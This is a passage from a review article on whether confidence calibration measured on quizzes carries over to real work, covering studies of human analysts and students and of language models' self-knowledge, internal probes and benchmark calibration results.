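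Their own explanation is that the analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers and policymakers. The analysts were also more underconfident on issues that mattered more for policy. Their forecasts were seldom one person's work, since a manager reviewed them and other experts often contributed. The officials answered alone, so comparing them with the analysts is partly comparing individuals with an organization that checks its answers.

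Mandel and Barnes left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were ambiguous. When they counted these as partial successes or failures, the Brier score worsened from 0.074 to 0.090, which is still very good. But forecasts made in real work are often this hard to score.

This is strong evidence that average overconfidence on quizzes does not generally carry over to the judgments people make at work. It is weaker evidence about individuals, because the three groups contained different people.

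Discrimination held up better than calibration. The officials' overconfidence cancelled out most of the value of their knowledge, but statements they rated as more likely were still true more often. The analysts' AUROC was 0.94. Even the physicians who overestimated the probability of pneumonia could tell which symptoms made it more likely.

Mandel and Barnes also tried correcting the analysts' forecasts by changing 75% to 90% and 90% to 100%, with matching changes below 50%. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 12.7 points to 4.6, although they had fitted the correction to the same forecasts. They advised other organizations not to copy the correction without first studying their own record. It would have made Friedman's officials even more overconfident by raising their 90% judgments, which were right 57% of the time, to 100%.

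### Whether the same people stay overconfident

Jonsson and Allwood (2003), in *Stability and variability in the realism of confidence judgments over time*, tested 79 Swedish high-school students to see whether the most overconfident people on one test are also the most overconfident on another. The students took a vocabulary test and a test of logical and spatial reasoning on three occasions, two weeks apart, with new questions each time. They rated their confidence in every answer.

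| | Vocabulary | Logical and spatial |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48.6% | 44.4% |
| Mean confidence | 46.9% | 56.1% |
| Overconfidence score | −0.017 | +0.117 |
| Correlation of the score between occasions | 0.53 to 0.59 | 0.23 to 0.50 |

Students who were more overconfident than their classmates on the vocabulary test tended to be so on the reasoning test too, with a correlation of 0.66 when each student's three results were averaged. But on average the students were almost perfectly calibrated in vocabulary and clearly overconfident in reasoning, where they were nine points more confident despite doing slightly worse. Jonsson and Allwood suggest that working through a problem in several steps leaves people with more information in favour of the answer they reach.

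Students' ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones was less stable. It correlated at 0.37 across the two tests, and on the reasoning test it correlated reliably between only one pair of occasions. With 20 questions per test, chance would have obscured any differences between students, so these results are weak evidence that students don't differ in this ability.

In *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, Li, Hale and Moore were more sceptical that overconfidence is a trait. They had 402 people predict baseball games, solve visual puzzles and guess strangers' weights from photographs, and retested 161 of them ten months later. People who overestimated their scores on one task did not consistently do so on the others. The same was true of overplacement (overrating oneself relative to others). Overprecision (excessive certainty) may have been more stable, but this depended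 on how the researchers measured it.

Differences in tasks and measures could help explain why the two studies seem to conflict. Both Swedish tests were school tests with five answer choices, while Li and colleagues used tasks with less in common. The Swedish students also rated their confidence in single answers, which mixes overestimation with overprecision. If overprecision is more stable than overestimation, it could account for much of the correlation between the Swedish tests.

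People's forecasting ability seems to last. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* reports that the skills of 743 tournament participants were "surprisingly consistent" over two years. But they were consistent within one activity, and in overall accuracy rather than calibration alone.

In 2007, Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff tested whether scores on a set of decision-making tasks predict how well people manage their lives. One task measured how well people's confidence matched their knowledge. People with better combined scores reported fewer bad outcomes of the kind that poor decisions can cause, even after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability and social background. This is some evidence that such tests measure something useful outside the laboratory, but it is not strong evidence about calibration, because the main result concerns the combined score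 and people reported their own life events.

So people who are better calibrated than others on one quiz tend to be better calibrated on a similar quiz, but there is little evidence that they are also better calibrated at work. None of these studies gave professionals a calibration quiz and then scored the same people's judgments at work.

### Why the form of the question matters

The form of a question can change how well calibrated people are, even when the subject stays the same. In 1999 Peter Juslin, Pia Wennerholm and Henrik Olsson reported that people who are close to calibrated on two-choice questions can be badly overconfident when they have to give a range. Someone might be well calibrated when judging whether a country has more than 20 million inhabitants, but the same person will often give far too narrow a range when asked for one that they are 90% sure contains the population.

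Juslin and other colleagues later suggested that this happens because people rely on a small sample of cases from memory. Suppose someone estimates a country's population by remembering the populations of four similar countries and giving the range from the smallest to the largest. If the fifth country is a random draw from the same group, it is equally likely to have any of the five size ranks. It will therefore be the smallest or the largest, and so outside the range, 40% of the time. If the person calls this a 90% range, they are overconfident by 30 percentage points.

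On the two-choice question, the person can instead use the share of remembered countries with more than 20 million inhabitants. That share is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but right on average. The range from four cases is too narrow on average, so the error will not cancel out over more questions of the same kind.

Practice may help people give well-calibrated ranges. In an experiment by Murphy and Winkler, experienced weather forecasters in Denver gave ranges for the day's high or low temperature, each with a probability. In their 1977 paper, Murphy and Winkler wrote that meteorologists can make reliable temperature forecasts.

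The format can also change who looks overconfident. Prims and Moore found that older people were surer of their beliefs when they assigned a probability to every possible score, but not when they gave a range. Li and colleagues compared four ways of measuring how sure people were that an estimate was about right: a set of probabilities, a range, a seven-point rating and a bet. The measures agreed less than they should have if they all captured the same thing.

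Wording also affects the probabilities people give. In one experiment, Friedman gave half of the officials a statement such as "ISIS has killed more civilians than Boko Haram" and the other half its reverse. The average probabilities for the two versions should add up to about 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%. The choice of facts cannot explain the excess, since both groups judged the same facts. The officials seem to have found it easier to think of reasons why a statement might be true than why it might be false. The tournament guarded against this problem by making forecasters give a probability for every possible outcome, with a total of 100%.

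### Whether training on a quiz helps elsewhere

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained people in calibration in 1980, and the benefits carried over only partly to other tasks. In a second experiment, they cut the longer course to three sessions and found the same pattern of learning and the same limited benefit on other tasks.

Even brief training can improve a quiz score. Friedman showed 689 officials a two-minute explanation of how overconfident earlier officials had been, including a calibration chart. Their average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for 643 officials who did not see it. About 91% of the improvement came from giving less extreme probabilities, which helps a group as overconfident as this one but would harm underconfident judges such as the Canadian analysts. Friedman tested the officials only once, immediately afterwards and on the same kind of questions, so the experiment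 does not show whether the lesson lasted or helped with other work.

The tournament is a better test of transfer. Moore and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams, with or without an hour of training before they made any forecasts.

| | Mean confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, with training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
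| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, with training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training cut overconfidence by about half among volunteers working alone, and the benefit lasted through the forecasting year. The reduction in teams was similar in size but not statistically significant by itself. About two-thirds of the improvement came from lower confidence and the rest from more correct forecasts.

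During the hour of training, people took a knowledge quiz, rated their confidence in their answers and then saw how accurate they had been. The training also included a warning about overconfidence and advice to check how often similar events had happened, average several opinions and use statistical models where possible. Everyone who was trained got all of these parts, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the quiz from that of the forecasting advice.

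## The view that language models have a general sense of what they know

People may have to learn calibration separately for each kind of work, through practice and feedback, but the same training prepares a language model for trivia, mathematics and programming. According to the view that calibration is a broad ability, this training also gives the model a general way to tell which questions it can answer. Good calibration on a quiz would then be evidence of good calibration in its other work.

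### Anthropic's experiments in 2022

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic collected the best-known evidence for this view in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Nearly all were base models, which have been trained to predict the next token of existing text but not to act as assistants.

The first experiments used multiple-choice questions and measured the model's confidence by the probability it assigned to each option letter. On BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, larger models were better calibrated, and the largest was well calibrated. Calibration was also good on logic puzzles that the models did poorly on. Across the BIG Bench tasks, calibration had no noticeable relation to accuracy, whereas people are usually overconfident on hard sets of questions.

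This result depended on the question format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse, because even the biggest model chose that option too rarely. Kadavath and colleagues pointed out that a model can do well on ordinary multiple-choice questions just by comparing the options, without judging whether any of them is right.

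The researchers had models check their own answers. A model answered an open question, then saw its answer again and had to say whether it was true or false. The probability it gave to "true", which the researchers called P(True), measures its confidence in an answer it has already given. They tested this on trivia, arithmetic, school maths problems, short Python programs and passages with the last word missing. Answers to which the largest model gave a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. The model judged an answer better when it was also shown several of its other attempts at the question, though the improvement was smaller for maths problems and programs than for short answers.

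P(True) was poorly calibrated unless the prompt included worked examples, and those examples came from the same set as the test questions. Adding more examples improved calibration but did little for discrimination. One would expect this if the examples mostly taught the model the base rate, so the experiment is weak evidence about calibration on an unfamiliar kind of task.

### What carried over from trivia

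The third set of experiments tested transfer directly. The researchers had a model answer each trivia question 30 times, then trained it to predict from the question alone how often it would be right. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". They trained one predictor only on trivia and another on four kinds of task, then tested both on five kinds, including those used in training.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
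|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Missing last word | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| School maths problems (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The trivia-trained predictor separated successes from failures on every new task, very well on arithmetic but only weakly on the missing words. Its calibration often didn't carry over, even on arithmetic. It was mostly underconfident on new tasks, and its confidence on the missing words was so low that its Brier score was far worse than the 0.25 of random guessing.

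Training on four tasks improved discrimination on the maths problems, which were new to both predictors, but it also turned underconfidence on them into overconfidence. Applying a correction that raised the first predictor's confidence to the second would have made the second more overconfident.

More impressively, P(IK) responded to information that the predictor had never seen in training. When Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model's confidence was 18%. It rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. On maths problems, correct hints raised confidence and hints for a different problem lowered it, but wrong hints partly misled the model.

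A predictor could largely predict whether a model knows an answer by judging how hard the question is for anyone. To test this, the researchers compared two models of the same size trained on different text. On trivia questions that only model A answered correctly, mean confidence was 46.3% for A and 40.9% for B. On questions that only B answered correctly, it was 40.8% for A and 47.7% for B. Confidence therefore depended partly on the particular model, but the difference was only about six points. An estimate of general difficulty can still help a user decide what to check, but it doesn't show what a particular model knows.

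### Why next-token training can produce calibrated answers

It is not obvious why a model trained to predict the next token should be calibrated about the meaning of a whole answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 answers to each question, treating "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer. The model's confidence was the share of samples that gave the most common answer, and the model was counted as right if that answer was correct.

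Suppose that on some set of questions, a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, but that answer is right for only 60% of the questions. During training, a model incurs a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the real text. Lowering the total probability of the most common answer to 60%, and raising the other answers in proportion, reduces the average penalty. Leaving out the part that stays the same, the penalties are:

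at 70%: −(0.6 × ln 0.7 + 0.4 × ln 0.3) ≈ 0.696

at 60%: −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) ≈ 0.673

A model that is miscalibrated in this way could therefore be improved easily, and training should make that improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its penalty.

A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely overall, it has to adjust its probabilities from the first word. This requires information about how likely it is to end up giving each answer, but not about which answer is correct. That information is easy to get for a question about the capital of France, but hard to get for a maths problem whose answer depends on a page of working.

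The theory therefore predicts calibration when the model was trained with this penalty, the questions resemble its training text, and the model can predict its own answers before it starts writing. Nakkiran and colleagues proved only weaker versions of two steps in the argument: that training finds the easy improvements, and that these adjustments are easy for a model that can predict its own answers.

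They tested the predictions in more than 650 experiments, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four sets of open-ended questions. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, even on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that its makers selected because they were hard for some of OpenAI's models. People, by contrast, are usually overconfident on questions selected because they are hard for people.

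The theory gives no reason to expect calibration from models trained further with rewards, and many of these were miscalibrated. It also predicts miscalibration when a model reasons before answering. Base models were calibrated on maths problems when they had to answer at once, but became underconfident when they worked through the same problems first. On the school maths problems, their most common answer was almost always right, even though it was only a weak plurality of their answers.

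Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed cause. They trained small add-ons for five base models to predict each model's final answers from the maths problem alone. Where the add-on's predictions were close, the model was also well calibrated. The evidence is thin because it comes from one family of models and one set of problems. But the method needs no answer key, so researchers could use it to predict whether calibration will hold on new questions.

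This is the best theoretical support for the broad view, because it gives a single cause of calibration that should work in any subject the training text covers well. It also limits the view, since calibration should then hold across subjects but not across all ways of answering.

### Internal signals that work across subjects

If a model has a general sense of what it knows, that sense might also show up in its internal activations. In that case, a probe that learns to predict whether the model's answers are right in one subject should work in others.

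Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested this on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations after it had read a trivia question but before it wrote anything. They then took the difference between the average activations for questions the model went on to get right and the average for those it got wrong, and used this difference as a direction. They scored each new question by how far the model's activations lay along that direction.

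The direction found with trivia also predicted whether the model would correctly answer questions about cities, birth years, Olympic medals and simple sums. It beat the best alternative method by 5 to 18 AUROC points on cities and by 10 to 22 on birth years. The alternatives included asking the model for its confidence and training a predictor on the text of the questions alone. That predictor did slightly better on trivia but much worse on the other subjects. The activations therefore seem to hold some information about a model's chances of answering correctly that an outside reader could not get from the question.

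The trivia direction failed on school maths problems, however, and more trivia examples did not help. The several steps in word problems are a likelier obstacle than the numbers, because the direction worked on sums like "5 plus 2". Nakkiran and colleagues also predict from their theory that a model's estimates of its own chance of being right become unreliable on problems with several steps.

Other researchers found much weaker transfer, even between sets of short questions. In *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probes trained on one dataset had AUROCs of only 0.39 to 0.66 on others. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.563 when a predictor moved between domains such as law and science. Some of these transfers were worse than chance, so the activity that predicted errors in one domain predicted right answers in another.

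Defenders of the broad view can blame the probes when they fail on new datasets. Wrong answers in one dataset may tend to be longer, for example, and a probe that learns this shortcut will fail elsewhere. To remove such shortcuts, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, added the word "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers and trained a probe to tell whether the added word was appropriate. Right and wrong answers were each followed by both words equally often, so an answer's length or style did not help the probe.

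After training only on trivia, their probes had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on one new set of factual questions and 0.57 to 0.68 on another. Conventional probes did better on trivia for two of the three models, but worse in five of the six tests on new questions. This would fit with conventional probes learning shortcuts, but the two kinds of probe also read the activations at different points in the text, so shortcuts may not explain the whole difference. All three models had only 2 to 3 billion parameters.

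Cho and colleagues also improved transfer by training a probe on several datasets together, which raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.91. But such a probe may be combining several separate signals. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) compared the directions for science questions, school biology and common misconceptions. In two of three small models, the directions were nearly at right angles, so knowing one gave almost no information about the others.

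Transfer can also work in only one direction. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) describes probes that predict the outcome of a model's check on its own answer. A probe trained on judging whether one sentence follows from another reached an AUROC of 0.934 on trivia, but one trained on trivia reached only 0.587 on the sentence task. A trivia quiz may therefore be a poor place to look for a general signal, even if one exists.

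Some internal signals of correctness appear in tasks closer to agents' work. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, describe earlier research in which an internal signal predicted whether programs were correct better than the model's stated confidence did, without running them. They warn that researchers had extracted this signal in only one way. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe reading activations 48 tokens into a model's reasoning predicted whether the eventual answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.758. But a second language model, trained to make the same prediction from the visible text, did about as well across questions. Much of the signal may therefore reflect the question or the written reasoning rather than information private to the model.

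Together, these studies provide evidence of a signal that is partly shared across factual subjects, but little evidence of a single signal that covers both recalling facts and solving problems in several steps.

### Whether newer and larger models are better calibrated

If calibration is part of general ability, it should improve as models become more capable. Kadavath and colleagues found that it did on multiple-choice questions, but Nakkiran and colleagues found no relation between accuracy and calibration in base models giving short answers, where even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. The results may differ because Kadavath and colleagues measured confidence by the probability of an answer letter, while Nakkiran and colleagues used agreement among free-form answers.

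More recent comparisons often use the Brier score, where lower is better. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the larger model in each generation had the better score. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, which was worse than the previous generation of Gemini models. In *What Am I Missing?* (2026), a probe's Brier score on maths problems improved from 0.157 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 0.121 for one with 14 billion.

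Brier scores can exaggerate the link, because they also improve when a model gets more answers right. A perfectly calibrated model that always states its average accuracy scores 0.24 if it is right 60% of the time and 0.09 if it is right 90% of the time.

In *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was right 83.8% of the time with a mean confidence of 83.8%, and its expected calibration error was only 0.027. Many other models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, had mean confidence of 99% to 100% but were right only 56% to 72% of the time. That much overconfidence implies a Brier score of at least about 0.26, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro scored a much better 0.103 on ConfidenceBench. If a model's calibration were a stable, general ability, its scores should not differ so much between two tests.

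In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to be better at telling the tasks they would solve from the ones they wouldn't. Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, so greater capability evidently doesn't guarantee better calibration.

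### What the view predicts for long tasks

The broad view makes several predictions about tasks that a model carries out over many steps:

- Before it starts, a model should give higher confidence to the tasks it will complete than to those it will fail, even on a kind of task for which it has had no training in confidence.
- Where average confidence is too high or too low, a simple correction fitted to some outcomes on the new tasks should repair most of the error, as long as discrimination has carried over.
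- The models that are best calibrated on quizzes should also be among the best on long tasks.
- Confidence should become more accurate as the work goes on. P(IK) rose when the model saw a useful article or hint, so an agent's confidence should likewise fall after a failed test or a dead end.

The models that people use as agents have usually had further training with rewards, and the outcome of a long task depends on work the model has not yet done. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory doesn't rule out calibration in these conditions but, unlike the broad view, it gives no reason to expect it. Poor calibration on long tasks would therefore count against the broad view but not against the theory.

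If a model can predict which tasks it will fail only slightly better than chance, that would be weak support for either, since it could do so by recognizing which tasks are hard for everyone. A stricter test would use long tasks to repeat Anthropic's comparison of two models. If models have a sense of their own abilities, each should predict its own failures better than an equally capable model can.

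## The view that a model's calibration depends on the test

On the opposing view, a calibration score describes a model on one test. The score would change if the questions were harder or chosen differently, or if the tester asked for confidence in another way. A model would then have no single level of calibration to carry over from a quiz to other work.

### Eleven models on the same questions

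The most direct evidence comes from Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), who compared 11 models from 2024 and 2025 in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They preregistered a set of analyses.

The researchers used five existing question sets and one of their own. On four of the existing sets, each model reasoned briefly, answered, and stated how likely it was to be right. On the fifth, HaluEval, the researchers supplied the answers, about half of them false. They told each model these were its own earlier answers and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. "Accuracy" on HaluEval was therefore 52% for every model.

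Across all the sets, mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The gap varied widely between tests, as the overconfidence scores of four models show (in percentage points).

| Question set | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | −15 | −2 | −5 | −5 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | −22 | −6 | −16 | −14 |
| BoolQ (true or false) | −3 | +14 | +8 | +8 |
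| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | −15 | +1 | +26 | +50 |
| HaluEval (supplied answers) | +2 | +8 | +44 | +24 |

GPT-4o stated 86% confidence on the logic puzzles but got only 36% of them right. On the science questions, it stated 92% confidence and got 97% right. Anyone who had tested it only on science would have called it slightly underconfident.

The models' calibration ranking also changed from test to test. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest expected calibration error of all 11 models on BoolQ (0.04) and HaluEval (0.02), but the highest on SciQ (0.15).

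The logic puzzles show that difficulty depends on the model as well as the questions. Seven models got fewer than half of them right and were overconfident by 26 to 55 points. The other four got at least 95% right and ranged from 15 points underconfident to 4 points overconfident. The researchers kept only the 86 of 230 puzzles to which every model gave a usable reply, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

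### LifeEval

Existing question sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. Each question gives the sex and current age of an American. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

Official US life tables give the chance of dying at each age, so the researchers could calculate the correct probability for any guess:

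chance of dying at age i = chance of surviving to age i × chance of then dying at that age

chance that the guess is within r years = sum of these chances from age (guess − r) to age (guess + r)

The true probability of a correct answer can be no higher than it would be for the best possible guess, and a question's difficulty is 1 minus that maximum. With a margin of one year, the models' mean confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, mean confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Widening the margin raised the true probability by 82 points but mean confidence by only 46.

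Michael and colleagues also calculated how steeply each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty. A slope of 0 would mean that confidence fell as much as difficulty rose, while a model that always stated the same confidence would have a slope of about 1.

| Model | Mean confidence | Mean true probability | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57% | 54% | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 54% | 0.09 |
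| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53% | 54% | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50% | 54% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 55% | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 80% | 53% | 1.00 |

The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had an average slope of 0.17, compared with 0.73 for the other six. The correlation between stated confidence and true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the rest.

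Some models may have done well because they had memorized the life tables. The researchers used another model as a judge and found strong signs of this in more than 70% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of o3's. The hard–easy effect remained when they removed every suspect reply, but that left only 35 to 45 questions for each of these three models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is better evidence that a model can track difficulty without having memorized the tables. Only one of its 751 replies showed strong signs of memorization, and its slope barely changed when they removed its suspect replies.

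### What the hard–easy effect can show

Merkle's algebra implies that almost any judge will show a hard–easy effect, so finding one in language models reveals little about how they form their confidence. Michael and colleagues themselves attribute the effect to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy. The limits of the confidence scale also contribute.

LifeEval avoids one of the statistical problems, the effect of lucky answers, because life tables give the true probability for each guess. The researchers had preregistered a plan to score each guess as right or wrong, and departing from it made the test better.

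The size of the effect is more informative than its direction. Slopes on the same questions ranged from 0.05 to 1.00, a real difference between models that a user could act on. Claude Haiku 3's confidence barely fell on harder questions, whereas DeepSeek-R1's fell nearly as much as it should have.

But a model with a low slope on LifeEval could still be poorly calibrated elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an overconfidence score of −1 point on LifeEval and +39 on the logic puzzles. Each LifeEval question includes the margin of error, and an answer is clearly harder to get right within one year than within 20. A logic puzzle contains no similar sign that the model's reasoning is about to go wrong. Recognizing a hard question and detecting one's own mistake may be different abilities, and consequential work often requires the second.

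The effect also does not show that models form confidence differently on each test. A model that reports 85% confidence on every question will be overconfident by 50 points on a test where it gets 35% right and underconfident by 12 points on a test where it gets 97% right. A defender of the broad view could call this habit stable and propose to correct for it, but that would mean lowering the model's confidence on the first test and raising it on the second, which requires knowing roughly how well the model will do on each.

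### Whether models respond to difficulty less than people do

Michael and colleagues describe the hard–easy effect in AI as a novel finding, but Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) had already reported a similar pattern in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level, and compared the results with Moore and Healy's data on people.

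All three models adjusted their confidence to difficulty less than people did. Claude and Llama gave nearly the same confidence on every question. The comparison with people is rough because Xu and colleagues could not obtain Moore and Healy's questions and used different ones.

They also found that calibration depended on when the model estimated its score. In one version, the model answered ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right. In another, it read the questions and estimated how many it could answer, without answering any. On expert physics, Claude got about a quarter of the questions right either way, but its calibration error was 65 percentage points when it estimated afterwards and 17 when it estimated beforehand. On college biology, where Claude got about 90% right, estimating beforehand raised the error from 8 points to 17. Estimating beforehand seems to have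 lowered the model's confidence generally, which helps on hard questions and can hurt on easy ones.

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave people and five models the same kind of yes-or-no reasoning problems. A program generated the problems, which were unlikely to have appeared in any model's training data. People got 66% of them right with a mean confidence of 70%. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as people but far more overconfident. The models' overconfidence ranged from about 20 points for o1 to 60 for GPT-3.5. Their mean confidence was similar even though their accuracy differed greatly.

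When people were completely certain, they were right 81% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were when equally certain. People's accuracy fell by about five points for every ten-point drop in their confidence, so they were slightly underconfident on the questions they found doubtful. The accuracy of GPT-4o and o1 fell by about 25 points for the same drop, so even a small dip in their confidence meant a much higher chance of error, though their stated confidence was still far too high. This is a failure of calibration more than of discrimination, and relabelling the confidence levels could correct much of it on questions like these.

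People and models were also unsure about different questions. The correlation between people's average confidence and the models' was only 0.08, so a user cannot judge how hard a question is for a model by how hard it looks to a person.

### Questions that earlier models got wrong

Gigerenzer and colleagues argued that people look overconfident because test-makers pick misleading questions. Some AI benchmark makers go further by testing each question on existing models and discarding the ones they answer correctly.

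*Humanity's Last Exam*, by Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), is a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions. Before anyone could submit a question, the organizers' system tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and on two more versions of o1 if it had no image. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed and went to human reviewers.

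SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, used a much weaker filter. As Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, the person writing a question saw four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question if at least one was wrong. If each answer independently had an 80% chance of being right, this rule would keep 59% of questions, because all four answers would be right 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A rule that all four must be wrong would keep only 0.16%.

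Filtering test questions can make a calibrated model look overconfident. If a model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 800 right, it is calibrated on those questions. But if a test-maker keeps the 200 questions it got wrong and only 200 of those it got right, the model's accuracy on the test is 50%, while its confidence is still 80%.

| Questions kept | Confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
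|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| 200 errors and 200 successes | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| 200 errors only | 80% | 0% | 80 points |

This assumes that the model would repeat its mistakes. If its errors were random, it would get 80% of any selection of questions right on the next attempt, and filtering would have no effect. The four main models used to filter questions for Humanity's Last Exam got only 2% to 8% of the text-only questions in the finished test right, so most of their errors were evidently not random.

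The claim that filtering inflates measured overconfidence is an inference from the filtering rules and the older dispute about quizzes. Phan and colleagues say that the filter partly explains the low accuracy on their test, but they do not say the same about calibration. Wei and colleagues do not make the argument for SimpleQA either.

There are good reasons to think the filter does not explain all of the measured overconfidence. A model's overconfidence cannot exceed the confidence it states, so a model that gave 10% confidence to every question in the exam could be overconfident by at most ten points, even if it got every question wrong. Phan and colleagues argue that models should recognize that such questions are beyond them, and many of the questions do look difficult, unlike "Canberra or Sydney?" One asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

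Results on SimpleQA also show that calibration on filtered questions depends on how the tester measures confidence. When models stated a percentage, they were consistently overconfident. When Wei and colleagues instead asked each question 100 times and counted how often the most common answer appeared, o1-preview was roughly calibrated. The base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were also well calibrated on SimpleQA by a similar measure, so a mild filter does not necessarily produce overconfidence.

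### Whether later models do better

If the filter caused much of the overconfidence, models not used in it should have smaller calibration errors. Four of the eight models that Phan and colleagues first tested were not used in the filter. On the text-only questions, their calibration errors averaged 81, compared with 85.5 for the four that were. (The exam's measure squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so it gives large gaps more weight than ECE does.) The difference between the two groups is small, but models of the same generation may share many mistakes.

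In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from late 2025 and early 2026 on the text-only questions, before and after correcting faulty questions and answers. They report calibration errors for seven of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy after corrections | Calibration error after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (a filter model) | 2% | 88 | – | – |
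| o1 (a filter model) | 8% | 84 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9% | 73 | – | – |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% | 73 | 29% | 63 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 56 | 48% | 49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 45 | 43% | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 40 | 47% | 32 |

Calibration errors fell from 73–89 points for the original eight models to 40–73 points for the later seven. But the later models also got many more questions right. If a model's confidence stays at 90% while its accuracy rises from 5% to 35%, the gap falls from 85 points to 55, even though the model is no better at judging its own answers. A model's accuracy plus its calibration error gives a rough upper limit on its mean confidence. That limit was 82% to 93% for the original models and 78% to 96% for the later ones. Higher accuracy could therefore explain most of the fall, although Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 were probably somewhat less confident than most of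 the original models. The questions had also been public for about a year, so some of the later models may have seen them in training.

The corrections also show that filtering raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong key, and the models answer all 20 correctly. The filter counts those answers as failures and keeps all 20 questions. If the models also fail a fifth of the 980 sound questions, the filter keeps those 196 too, and the share with wrong keys rises from 2% to about 9%.

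Zhai and colleagues verified 668 of the exam's 2,500 questions without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions affected only the worked solutions, which do not count towards the score. On the questions where they changed the problem or the answer, calibration errors fell from a range of 59–83 to 27–47, so much of the apparent overconfidence on those questions came from errors in the benchmark. Because models helped to propose and check the corrections, some new answer keys may favour models' answers, though experts made the final decisions.

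SimpleQA has faults too. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of its questions had problems, and Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later built *SimpleQA Verified* to address its incorrect labels, duplicated questions and uneven choice of topics.

### Post-training and the chat format

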